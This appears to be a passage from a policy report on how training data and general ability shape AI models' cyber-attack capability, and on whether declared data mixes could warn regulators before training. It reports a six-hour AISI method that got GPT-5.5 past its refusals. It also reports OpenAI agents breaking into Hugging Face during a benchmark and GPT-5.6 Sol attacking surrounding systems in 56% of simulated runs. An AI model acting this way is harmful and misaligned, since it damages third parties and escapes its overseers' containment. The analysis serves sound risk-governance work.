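The problem is worse if, as Anthropic says, Mythos Preview acquired its skills without targeted training, because then the lack of such training can't explain why Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview built a working Firefox exploit in 70.8% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%, and by Anthropic's account neither was trained to do this. Something else must explain that difference, and it might also explain the larger difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

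The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic started adding cyber training with Mythos 5. But the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which Epoch AI calls modest, doesn't look like the result of a major new kind of training. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with overlapping margins of error. Cyber scores also rose slightly, except for a larger gain on Firefox. Small gains in both are roughly what one would expect if general ability drives cyber ability.

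If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Claude models show that a general model can become a capable attacker without targeted practice. How much more capable that practice would have made them is unknown, so they are weaker evidence of what withholding it achieves.

### Opus 5.5 closes the gap

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5 and reported that it met or exceeded both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its card. To match Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 would need a 98.0% success rate on the Firefox test, almost double that of Opus 5, and 17 full exploits on OSS-Fuzz, where Opus 5 had 4.

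Either Anthropic changed its training policy, or general gains were enough to close the gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives some direct support for the second explanation, because it puts Opus 5.5 at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1, with the same parameters and stricter safeguards. If hacking depends mostly on general ability, a model that equals Mythos 5.1 in general should also equal it in hacking.

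But Opus 5 was also close to Mythos 5 in general ability. Anthropic described it as comparable on many evaluations and in AI research, and ahead in some cases, yet it was far behind at finishing exploits. The Opus and Mythos models were close in general ability in both July and September, but only in July was there a large gap in exploitation. General benchmarks may be too coarse to show a difference that matters for exploits, or Opus 5.5 may have had training that Opus 5 lacked.

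The missing sentence in the summary for Opus 5.5 is consistent with a change of policy, but it is weak evidence of one. Anthropic could have dropped the sentence for many other reasons, including that it no longer helped to explain the results. The company had described Opus 5's weaker exploitation as the result of a choice, so it would have been awkward to then say that a model without cyber training matched its strongest cyber model.

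If Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model to pass Mythos Preview's April score on Firefox, the Opus line took between three and a half and five and a half months after Mythos Preview appeared to do so. Withholding cyber training would then have delayed the Opus line by less than half a year, even if it accounts for the whole gap.

### Other reasons why Opus 5 might have lagged

The Mythos models may be larger than Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5, and thezvi suggests that bigger models still do better on the most demanding tasks. If so, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would be mostly due to training compute rather than the absence of cyber tasks.

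Opus 5.5 counts somewhat against this. It matched Mythos 5.1 despite costing 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, so strong exploitation at least doesn't require a high running cost. But price is a poor guide to size, because a model also costs less to run if it needs fewer tokens to finish a job.

Reduced effort could also explain low cyber scores. Anthropic saw the effect of effort in a test unrelated to security, in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speed-up, while the older Opus 4.7 averaged a 51-fold one. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A similar habit would lower a model's cyber scores even if the model had lost no knowledge.

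In half of the ExploitBench runs, the testing software told the model to keep going whenever it stopped before its 300 turns were up. These reminders raised the average number of achievements by 0.5 for Opus 5, 0.3 for Mythos 5 and 0.4 for Opus 4.8. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 was about 4.6, so quitting early explains little of it. But the reminders can't make a model think harder within each turn, and the settings that affect this may have differed between models. According to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic ran that model's original cyber tests at default effort and without extended thinking. For Opus 5 on ExploitBench, Anthropic used higher effort settings and raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours. Some of Mythos Preview's scores come from later runs, but comparisons between the two models may still favour Opus 5.

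A model's willingness to help could also affect its scores. The misuse filters are separate programs that block requests, so turning them off leaves in place any reluctance the model learned in training. Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. This reluctance might lower exploitation scores more than discovery scores, because a request to write an exploit sounds worse than a request to look for bugs. By contrast, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared, and it helped most often with legitimate security work.

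Outright refusals can explain only part of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in the Firefox results. Mythos 5's rate of working exploits was 36 percentage points higher, but Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts, so it can't have refused outright in more than 12.8% of them. Most of the gap must come from attempts in which Opus 5 made some progress but didn't produce a working exploit, though it may have become reluctant partway through some of these.

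### What counts as a cyber task

Anthropic could follow its policy strictly and still do a lot of training relevant to cyber capability, depending on how the policy is read. The cards rule out deliberate training on "cybersecurity tasks", while Quartz wrote of cyber-focused training and SecurityWeek of offensive cyber tasks. Repairing a known vulnerability in an image viewer, for example, is a cybersecurity task but not an offensive one. If the same repair appears in a general programming exercise as "fix this crash", a developer might not count it as a security task.

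Experiments by Luo and colleagues showed that training on ordinary agent tasks also raises cyber scores. Some of Opus 5's largest general gains over Opus 4.8 were in agentic coding and long projects, so it presumably had plenty of this training, which could account for some of its improvement in hacking.

The word "tasks" also suggests practice in post-training. A developer could leave out every such task and still pretrain the model on security manuals, published exploits and competition write-ups. Anthropic describes the training data for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in nearly identical terms, as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic mentions filtering the data but doesn't say what it removes. These descriptions cover both a model that achieved code execution in 2 ExploitBench runs and one that did so in 222.

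The synthetic data could be especially important, because if some of it came from a Mythos model working on ordinary software, Opus 5 may have learned that model's way of working without training on any attacks. In the earlier experiments, small models gained a lot from imitating stronger ones, and there is no obvious reason large ones wouldn't. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it used such data.

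Test flaws may also have leaked into Opus 5's training data, which runs to May 2026. Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the Firefox test by then, and ExploitBench also uses flaws with public patches. On OSS-Fuzz, where the model has to find its own flaw in fully patched software, Opus 5 closed the smallest share of the gap to Mythos 5 in full exploits. Leakage on the other tests would produce this pattern, but the OSS-Fuzz task may just be harder.

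The strongest models can build exploits beyond those they could have memorized from published work. In its article on the two exploit benchmarks, Anthropic quotes an analysis of a run in which Mythos Preview carried out an exploit technique that had no public description. This is a single example, and it comes from a different model.

### One model, two checkpoints

Checkpoints of the same model can differ in ability, but a comparison between two models treats each model as having one level. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones twice as often as the early checkpoint.

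When AISI tested Mythos 5 on this range, it finished 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The earlier checkpoint had finished 3, so the two checkpoints differed more from each other than the later one did from the next model. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance, but Epoch AI saw the same pattern across other tests.

This limits what anyone can learn from a statement about a model's training. Two checkpoints of one model share a name, a system card and nearly all of their training data. Either the later stages included cyber practice, and a brief period of it had a large effect, or they contained only more general training, and hacking ability improves quickly even without cyber practice.

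The timing of tests adds more noise. AISI tested early checkpoints of both Mythos 5 and Opus 5, while Anthropic ran most of its own evaluations on the final versions. AISI's results may therefore understate the released models' capabilities, possibly by different amounts.

### Tests from outside Anthropic

Nearly all the evidence on the Claude models comes from Anthropic, which sells them. Anthropic wrote the OSS-Fuzz test, developed the Firefox test with Mozilla, and chose which results to publish. In its ExploitGym runs, each model judged its own successful exploits. Anthropic also benefits if its public model looks weaker at exploitation than its restricted one. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong, and Anthropic does publish results that complicate its account, such as Sonnet 5's drop on CyberGym. But the confusion over Opus 4.8 shows that errors can easily go uncorrected when nobody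 else can rerun a test.

The main independent check comes from AISI, which ran Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Besides The Last Ones, it used Doing Life and Cooling Tower. Doing Life is a similar company network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

| Range | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
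|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Doing Life, furthest step of 23 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Cooling Tower, completed attempts | none | none | 3 of 10 |

AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had a foothold inside. No model led on all three ranges. On Doing Life, Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On Cooling Tower, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

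This differs from Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 is clearly behind Mythos 5, probably because the tests require different skills. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker there rarely has to write a difficult browser exploit, but it needs to explore, keep track of what it has found and link many steps together, all skills that general agent training would teach. So withholding cyber tasks may have limited Opus 5's exploit development, but it didn't visibly weaken the model's attacks on whole networks.

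That conclusion applies only to undefended targets. The ranges record suspicious activity but nobody acts on it, and the model starts inside the network. Tests with a human defender who responded to the first alarm might reveal differences between the models that these tests can't.

### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI's specialised models may not show what adding cyber training does to a strong general model, because a company can build a cyber model by teaching it new skills, by making it refuse less often, or both. GPT-6 Cyber scored six points higher than GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, but the scores don't show which of these explains the gap.

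A small difference in refusals could explain the whole six-point gap between the two models on ExploitGym. Suppose they were equally skilled, but Astra declined one task in eight, and the declined tasks were no easier or harder than the rest. Astra would then score seven eighths of GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5%, or 42.4%, which matches its actual score. There is no evidence that Astra did this.

Anthropic's results show how much misuse filters can lower a model's measured cyber capability. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the bugs in CyberGym without the filters and 1.0% with them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an even clearer case because they have identical parameters and therefore identical training data. Fable 5's filters triggered in 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, and blocked requests normally go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, which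 built a working Firefox exploit in 8.8% of attempts. Mythos 5 did so in 88.4%. Training data therefore cannot explain the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Comparing a cyber model with a version of its general counterpart that doesn't refuse requests would isolate the added skill. Anthropic, for instance, makes such "helpful-only" copies of its models during training and uses them in some safety tests. If GPT-6 Cyber still scored six points higher than a helpful-only Astra, with the same time limit and software, the extra training would probably be the cause.

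Attackers don't need the specialised model if they can get past the general model's refusals. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a single method that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test, including requests in long agent sessions. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. An attacker with such a method would have the general model's full skill, regardless of which part of its training produced it.

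## Could a declared data mix serve as a warning before training?

Regulators who want a warning before training have to work from a developer's plans, and at present they mostly ask about planned compute. A developer could also declare its data mix by stating in writing the kinds and amounts of data it intends to use at each stage. This declaration would contain information that a compute figure lacks, but some of its most important entries would cover very small amounts of data and be easy to leave out.

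### The compute thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses one if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must carry out or commission adversarial testing, among other duties, as Tech Jacks Solutions explains. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers budget compute long in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

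The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists among the main changes a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and later dates for the rules on high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, reports that they rolled back nothing already in force. The compute threshold had applied since August 2025, so it still stands in December 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA wanted a higher threshold and complained that the proposed amendments kept an "outdated" figure.

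California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

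Llama 3 70B, the model in the earlier compute example, falls below both thresholds, and neither depends on the kind of data.

### Where the law already covers data

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk tier even if it is below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, benchmark results and the number of users. The EU therefore already has a legal basis for considering data. But the annex doesn't define quality or set a threshold for high quality, and an excellent data set can contain nothing about security.

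Two other rules require developers to publish information about their data. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training and has fields for the types of source, such as public datasets, licensed data, web crawls, user data and synthetic data, and for the total size of each modality. For text, the size field offers only three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Most large models in the middle range could differ a thousandfold in the amount of security data they contain and still report the same size range.

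The list of websites is probably the most informative part for cyber capability. A developer that crawls the web must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it collected, with a shorter list for small companies. A reader could check the list for well-known security sites but couldn't tell how much text came from each. The list also leaves out sites whose text entered the mix through someone else's dataset.

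California's AB 2013, also in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The summary must include the sources, the types of data, the number of data points (which may be a general range) and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, so the maker of a specialised security model might not have to publish one.

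Both summaries are due when the model is released. They could help researchers test whether training data predicts cyber capability, but they come too late to serve as a warning before training.

### The biological precedent

One US rule set compute thresholds that depended on the kind of training data. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

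The lower threshold made sense because biological models are specialised and much smaller than chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, used about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. Biological sequences are also easy to recognise. DNA uses four letters and proteins use twenty, so a simple program can separate them from ordinary text and count them.

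Security data has no such alphabet, because exploits are written in the same programming languages as ordinary software. The word "primarily" would be a bigger problem, because security data can be a tiny share of the training mix. The added text in Cisco's specialised security model made up only 0.03% of its training data, and the agent runs in the Amazon experiments made up a far smaller fraction. If regulators copied the biological rule and replaced "biological sequence data" with "security data", the rule would probably cover no capable models.

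The rule would work better if it applied to each stage of training separately. Security data made up all or most of the added stage in the Cisco and Amazon projects, so the rule would then cover both, regardless of how much compute they used. But it would also cover models that pose little danger, since Cisco's text mainly improved answers to questions about security. A developer could also escape the rule by mixing practice on security tasks with enough practice on other tasks, which developers of general-purpose models already do for reasons unrelated to the rule.

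### What developers disclose

The largest developers disclose much less than such a rule would require. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5 in two sentences, using much the same general terms as for its earlier models. The description for Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small model, is almost identical. Neither description gives the amount or share of any type of data.

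Apertus 1.5 is at the other extreme. It is a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from Swiss public research institutions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) name every dataset in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* and publish the training recipes, and anyone can download all the data. They also published a summary that follows the EU template.

| Document | Amounts by type of data | Share of security data | Practice tasks |
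|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's description of Opus 5.5 | None | Impossible to compute | Not listed |
| AB 2013 summary | Number of data points, possibly as a range | Impossible to compute from the required fields | No required list |
| EU training summary | Broad size ranges | Impossible to compute from the required fields | No required list |
| Apertus 1.5 report | Tokens or examples at each stage | Not given, but anyone can count it in the public data | Listed by type and number |

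The Apertus figures are detailed enough to calculate the share of code. Code made up 7.4% of the text in the first two stages of the new pretraining and 21.3% in the third. Allowing for images and audio, the 8B model trained on about 211 billion tokens of code out of 4.0 trillion, or 5.3%. The 70B model trained on about 111 billion out of 2.0 trillion, or 5.5%. The shares are almost the same, but the 8B model trained on nearly twice as much code, which a declaration that gave only shares would not show.

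The declared data mix has no separate figure for security text. The largest web collection, dclm-edu, supplied about 1.1 trillion of the 8B model's tokens. If 0.1% to 0.5% of it concerns security, as in web text generally, it contributed roughly 1 to 5 billion tokens of security text. But dclm-edu favours educational pages, which may contain more security text than average or less. Anyone with enough computing power could count the security text directly.

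The data for the later stages of training is easier to interpret. The fine-tuning data includes about 221,000 text examples of tool use, none of which Xu and colleagues label as security work. The reinforcement learning used 349,300 practice tasks, including 37,200 in competitive programming, 100,000 in mathematics and 1,600 legal exam questions. None of the listed sources is a set of hacking tasks.

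### What the Apertus assessment adds

Before Apertus 1.5 was released, the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland also tested its offensive cyber capability. The developers gave Orange access to the models, including versions with their refusals removed. Only a short summary of the result is public. Orange found that the models were of limited use to an attacker, performed well below other common open-weight models, and didn't follow the required output formats reliably enough to automate an attack.

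The summary gives no scores, so a precise comparison isn't possible. Still, someone who read the list of practice tasks before training could have guessed that the models would make poor agents. Xu and colleagues left tool use out of the reinforcement learning, and none of the fine-tuning examples combined written reasoning with a tool call. As a result, the models produce no tool calls when they have to reason first.

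Other measures would have given less warning of this weakness. The 70B model scored 56.7% on WMDP, which covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.1%. The two were also within 1.5 points of each other on a test of single-turn tool calls. The 70B model's training compute, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over both generations of Apertus, was similar to that of Llama 3 70B. If Llama was among the models Orange had in mind, neither compute nor knowledge would have predicted the difference. But this is only one case, and it is easier to find the explanation in a training record after seeing the result.

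Apertus 70B is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its developers published their data voluntarily. Companies whose models are far above the threshold publish much less, so the best available declaration is for a model where there is little need for a warning.

### What a useful declaration would contain

A useful declaration would list the amount of data separately for each training stage, because a small collection can have a large effect when it makes up most of a late stage. It would distinguish unique tokens from repeated ones. For reinforcement learning, it would list the types of practice task, the number of different tasks and the planned number of attempts. An invented example follows.

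| Stage | Entry | Declared amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All data | 20 trillion tokens |
| Pretraining | Code | 3 trillion tokens |
| Pretraining | Security writing | 40 billion tokens, 25 billion of them unique |
| Pretraining | Exploit material | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Agent runs on ordinary software | 200,000 runs |
| Fine-tuning | Agent runs on security tasks | 5,000 runs, generated by a named stronger model |
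| Reinforcement learning | Reproducing known bugs | 12,000 tasks, 64 attempts each |
| Reinforcement learning | CTF tasks | 500 tasks, 64 attempts each |
| Reinforcement learning | Exploit development | None |

The 5,000 security runs would be a tiny fraction of all the tokens, but they may predict the model's CTF scores better than the 40 billion tokens of security writing.

The entry for those runs names the model that generated them because 5,000 runs from a weak model and 5,000 from an expert one could have very different effects. Generated data can also carry traits nobody intended. The Apertus models sometimes claim that another company made them, although Xu and colleagues found no other company's identity in the post-training data. They suspect the trait came from text written by other models, either on the web or in the reasoning examples they used. If a model can pick up a false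 identity this way, it might also pick up some of another model's working habits.

### Counting security text with a classifier

Developers would need to count security text in the same way, or their figures wouldn't be comparable. The Primus and RedSage teams, for instance, found very different shares of security text in the same web collection. A regulator could publish one classifier, with fixed cut-offs, and require all developers to run it over their training data.

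The raw count would still be misleading, because security text is rare. Suppose 0.2% of documents concern security, and the classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of all the others. It will flag

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.005 × 99.8% ≈ 0.68%

of the documents, more than three times the true share. Nearly three quarters of the flagged documents will have nothing to do with security.

If the regulator knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

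true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.679% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.2%, the right answer. But if the regulator believed the false-alarm rate was 0.6% instead of 0.5%, it would calculate a share of 0.09%, less than half the true one. Each developer's data will have its own false-alarm rate, so people would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged documents by hand every time.

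Exploit material is rarer, so the count for it would be even less certain. There are few enough practice tasks that a regulator could read a sample.

### Relabelling and late changes of plan

If a declaration can trigger burdensome rules, developers will have a reason to make it look harmless. The easiest way is to change the labels, for instance by listing the repair of security flaws as ordinary debugging. A classifier that checks the content would catch the crudest cases, but not real substitutes such as general agent training, which gave about half the benefit of security runs in the experiment on repairing vulnerabilities. A developer might switch to these substitutes without intending to deceive. Anthropic says Claude models have also become good at cyberattacks without deliberate cyber training, so an honest declaration with no security tasks would not show that a model is safe.

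The data used in training can also differ from the declared mix when nobody has anything to hide. The Apertus team had to discard its first attempt at training the 8B model, partly because the text mix was missing much of its code, mathematics and high-quality English web text. The data was spread over personal folders with no central list, and the software that started the run found only some of it. A declaration written beforehand would have listed code that the model was not being trained on.

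The team made other changes deliberately. It trained the 70B model on half the planned tokens to free up computers for its next project, and it dropped tool-use tasks from reinforcement learning because the servers hosting the tools were too slow. Near the end of the 70B model's pretraining, some datasets ran out and the mix drifted from the plan. Faulty software also removed an entire dataset because a single sample overlapped with a test, but the team caught this error before training.

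A single declaration before training would therefore go out of date quickly. Xu and colleagues fixed the list of datasets before each pretraining stage began, and developers could naturally file an update at that point. Regulators could also require an update before any new type of practice task is introduced. Small corrections would be routine, but a developer adding 10,000 exploit tasks in the last month of training would have to disclose them first.

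### Training by other people

A declaration covers only the developer's own training. Once anyone can download a model, others can train it on additional data that the original developer can't report. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. The Cyber-Zero runs raised Qwen3's compute by about 0.002%. A company could therefore turn a general model into a much better hacking agent while staying far below this limit.

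Regulators could require developers to declare any added training stage that consists mainly of security tasks, regardless of how much compute it uses. Established companies would probably comply, but criminals wouldn't. For open-weight models, regulators would do better to ask in advance how capable the model could become after cheap further training. Answering that requires experiments on the finished model, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

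### Checking a declaration

An outsider can check a developer's data mix only very roughly from the finished model. A regulator would need access to the data or to records of the training run, and developers regard both as trade secrets. Inspectors could examine random samples on the company's premises without taking copies.

The developer could also commit to its declared data mix before training by giving the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each data file. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from the file, and any edit to the file changes the string. The regulator wouldn't see the data, but inspectors could later confirm that the developer hadn't altered the files. This would prove which files the developer declared, but not that it trained on nothing else.

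Inspectors could test for hidden data by repeating parts of the training from saved checkpoints and checking whether they get the same result. Suppose they divide a run into 1,000 equal segments and repeat ten of them at random. If a developer had secretly replaced a tenth of the data throughout training, almost any segment would reveal it. But if the secret data were a small collection of agent runs that fitted into one segment, inspectors would have only a 1% chance of choosing that segment. They would do better to check the late stages much more closely than the early ones.

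Records of computer time wouldn't reveal such a small addition either. Restarts, saving checkpoints and other delays slowed the training of the 70B Apertus model by about 30%, and a developer could hide a few hours of extra training in delays that long. Regulators would have to rely partly on penalties for false statements and on employees who report them.

### When only 31% of warnings are right

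Suppose developers plan 100 training runs, ten of which would produce a model above an agreed danger line. An indicator based on the declared data mix flags eight of the ten, but also 18 harmless runs. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the error rates of a real indicator of this kind.

| | Would cross the line | Would not cross it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
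| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 warnings (31%) are right, but the indicator is still informative. A flagged run is three times as likely as an average run to cross the line, and an unflagged run has a 2.7% risk of doing so.

This warning would be quite useful for deciding which models to test. A regulator that tested the 26 flagged models would find eight of the ten dangerous ones, assuming the tests worked, while testing 26 at random would find two or three. If a thorough test costs 1% of a training run, testing the 18 harmless models would cost less than a fifth of one run. The regulator would still want to run some basic tests on the other 74 models, because two of them are dangerous.

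As a trigger for a ban, the same indicator would stop 18 harmless runs in order to stop eight dangerous ones, and two more would go ahead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Intervening makes sense if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the warning is right, H is the harm that intervening would prevent if it is right, and C is the cost of intervening. With p = 0.31, the harm must be at least 3.25 times the cost. A test easily meets that standard. A ban might meet it too if the harm were catastrophic, but a regulator who believed that would also have to worry about the two runs the indicator missed.

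A ban also gives developers a much stronger reason to disguise their data. If relabelling hid half of the dangerous runs that would have triggered a warning, only 4 of 22 warnings (18%) would be right. And because nobody trains a banned model, the regulator cannot learn whether the warning was correct. Testing the model would show whether the indicator worked and help to improve it.

The share of warnings that are right depends on how common dangerous runs are. With the same error rates, about 4% of warnings would be right if one run in 100 would cross the line, and 80% if half would. As general capability rises, more runs may cross any fixed line, and eventually it would be simpler to test every large model.

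The indicator also has to identify dangerous runs better than compute does. If regulators flagged the 26 runs that used the most compute and caught seven of the ten dangerous ones, the data mix would add only one more, which might not justify the work of collecting and checking declarations. If they caught only three using compute, the case for declarations would be strong.

### Small trial runs

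A developer could test a data mix at a small scale instead of judging it from its description. The Apertus team did this for each new text source. It trained a small model for 40,000 steps on web text, then for another 10,000 on better text, with the candidate source replacing 30% of the data in the second phase. For specialised sources such as legal or medical text, it required better results on tests in that field. A developer could do the same with a security collection and a security test, and submit the result with its declaration.

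Such trials measure an effect that a declaration only suggests, but like mixing laws, they can't cover exploit development, because small models mostly score zero on it. The results also don't always carry over to larger models. In the Apertus project, small experiments pointed to a higher learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model), which contributed to the failure of the first 8B run. Adding images and audio also reduced the 8B model's skill with text more than the 70B model's.

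For agent runs and practice tasks, the developer could run a better trial by briefly training its previous large model on a sample of the planned tasks and testing it on new exploits before and after. This wouldn't show how the tasks would affect a stronger model, but it would avoid the problem of zero scores. It would cost far more than reading a declaration and far less than the full run.

### Why OpenAI slowed training in August 2026

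OpenAI is the best-known example of a company slowing its training over cyber risk. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running the ExploitGym test. Early test results also indicated that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

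A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) states that the company could not rule this out based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

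After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run longer and did smaller training runs and tests first. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on August 28, and by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical level.

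Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That is a fair description of the Astra delay, but the wider slowdown was also about whether OpenAI could control its models. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI does not name training compute or the data mix as a reason for slowing down in any of the three posts.

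The episode is good evidence for testing models during development. The tests measured a dangerous capability directly before release, so OpenAI didn't have to infer it from the training data. But by then the model already existed, and someone could have stolen it or it could have acted without permission. The Hugging Face break-in shows that even a cyber test can do damage if the model isn't properly contained. In later simulations of that test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, although Astra never did.

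An earlier warning might have given OpenAI time to prepare. When it found that Astra might be at the Critical level, it had to pause any work on the model that didn't meet its new security requirements. In mid-August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Its new monitoring also needed about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A developer that expected a large gain in cyber capability could prepare secure systems and set aside computing power for monitoring before training began, even if the forecast had only a 31% chance of being right.

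Most of the training that OpenAI held back was reinforcement learning, the stage where a list of practice tasks would be most informative. OpenAI hasn't published the tasks in its largest run, so outsiders can't tell whether a declared mix would have served as a warning.
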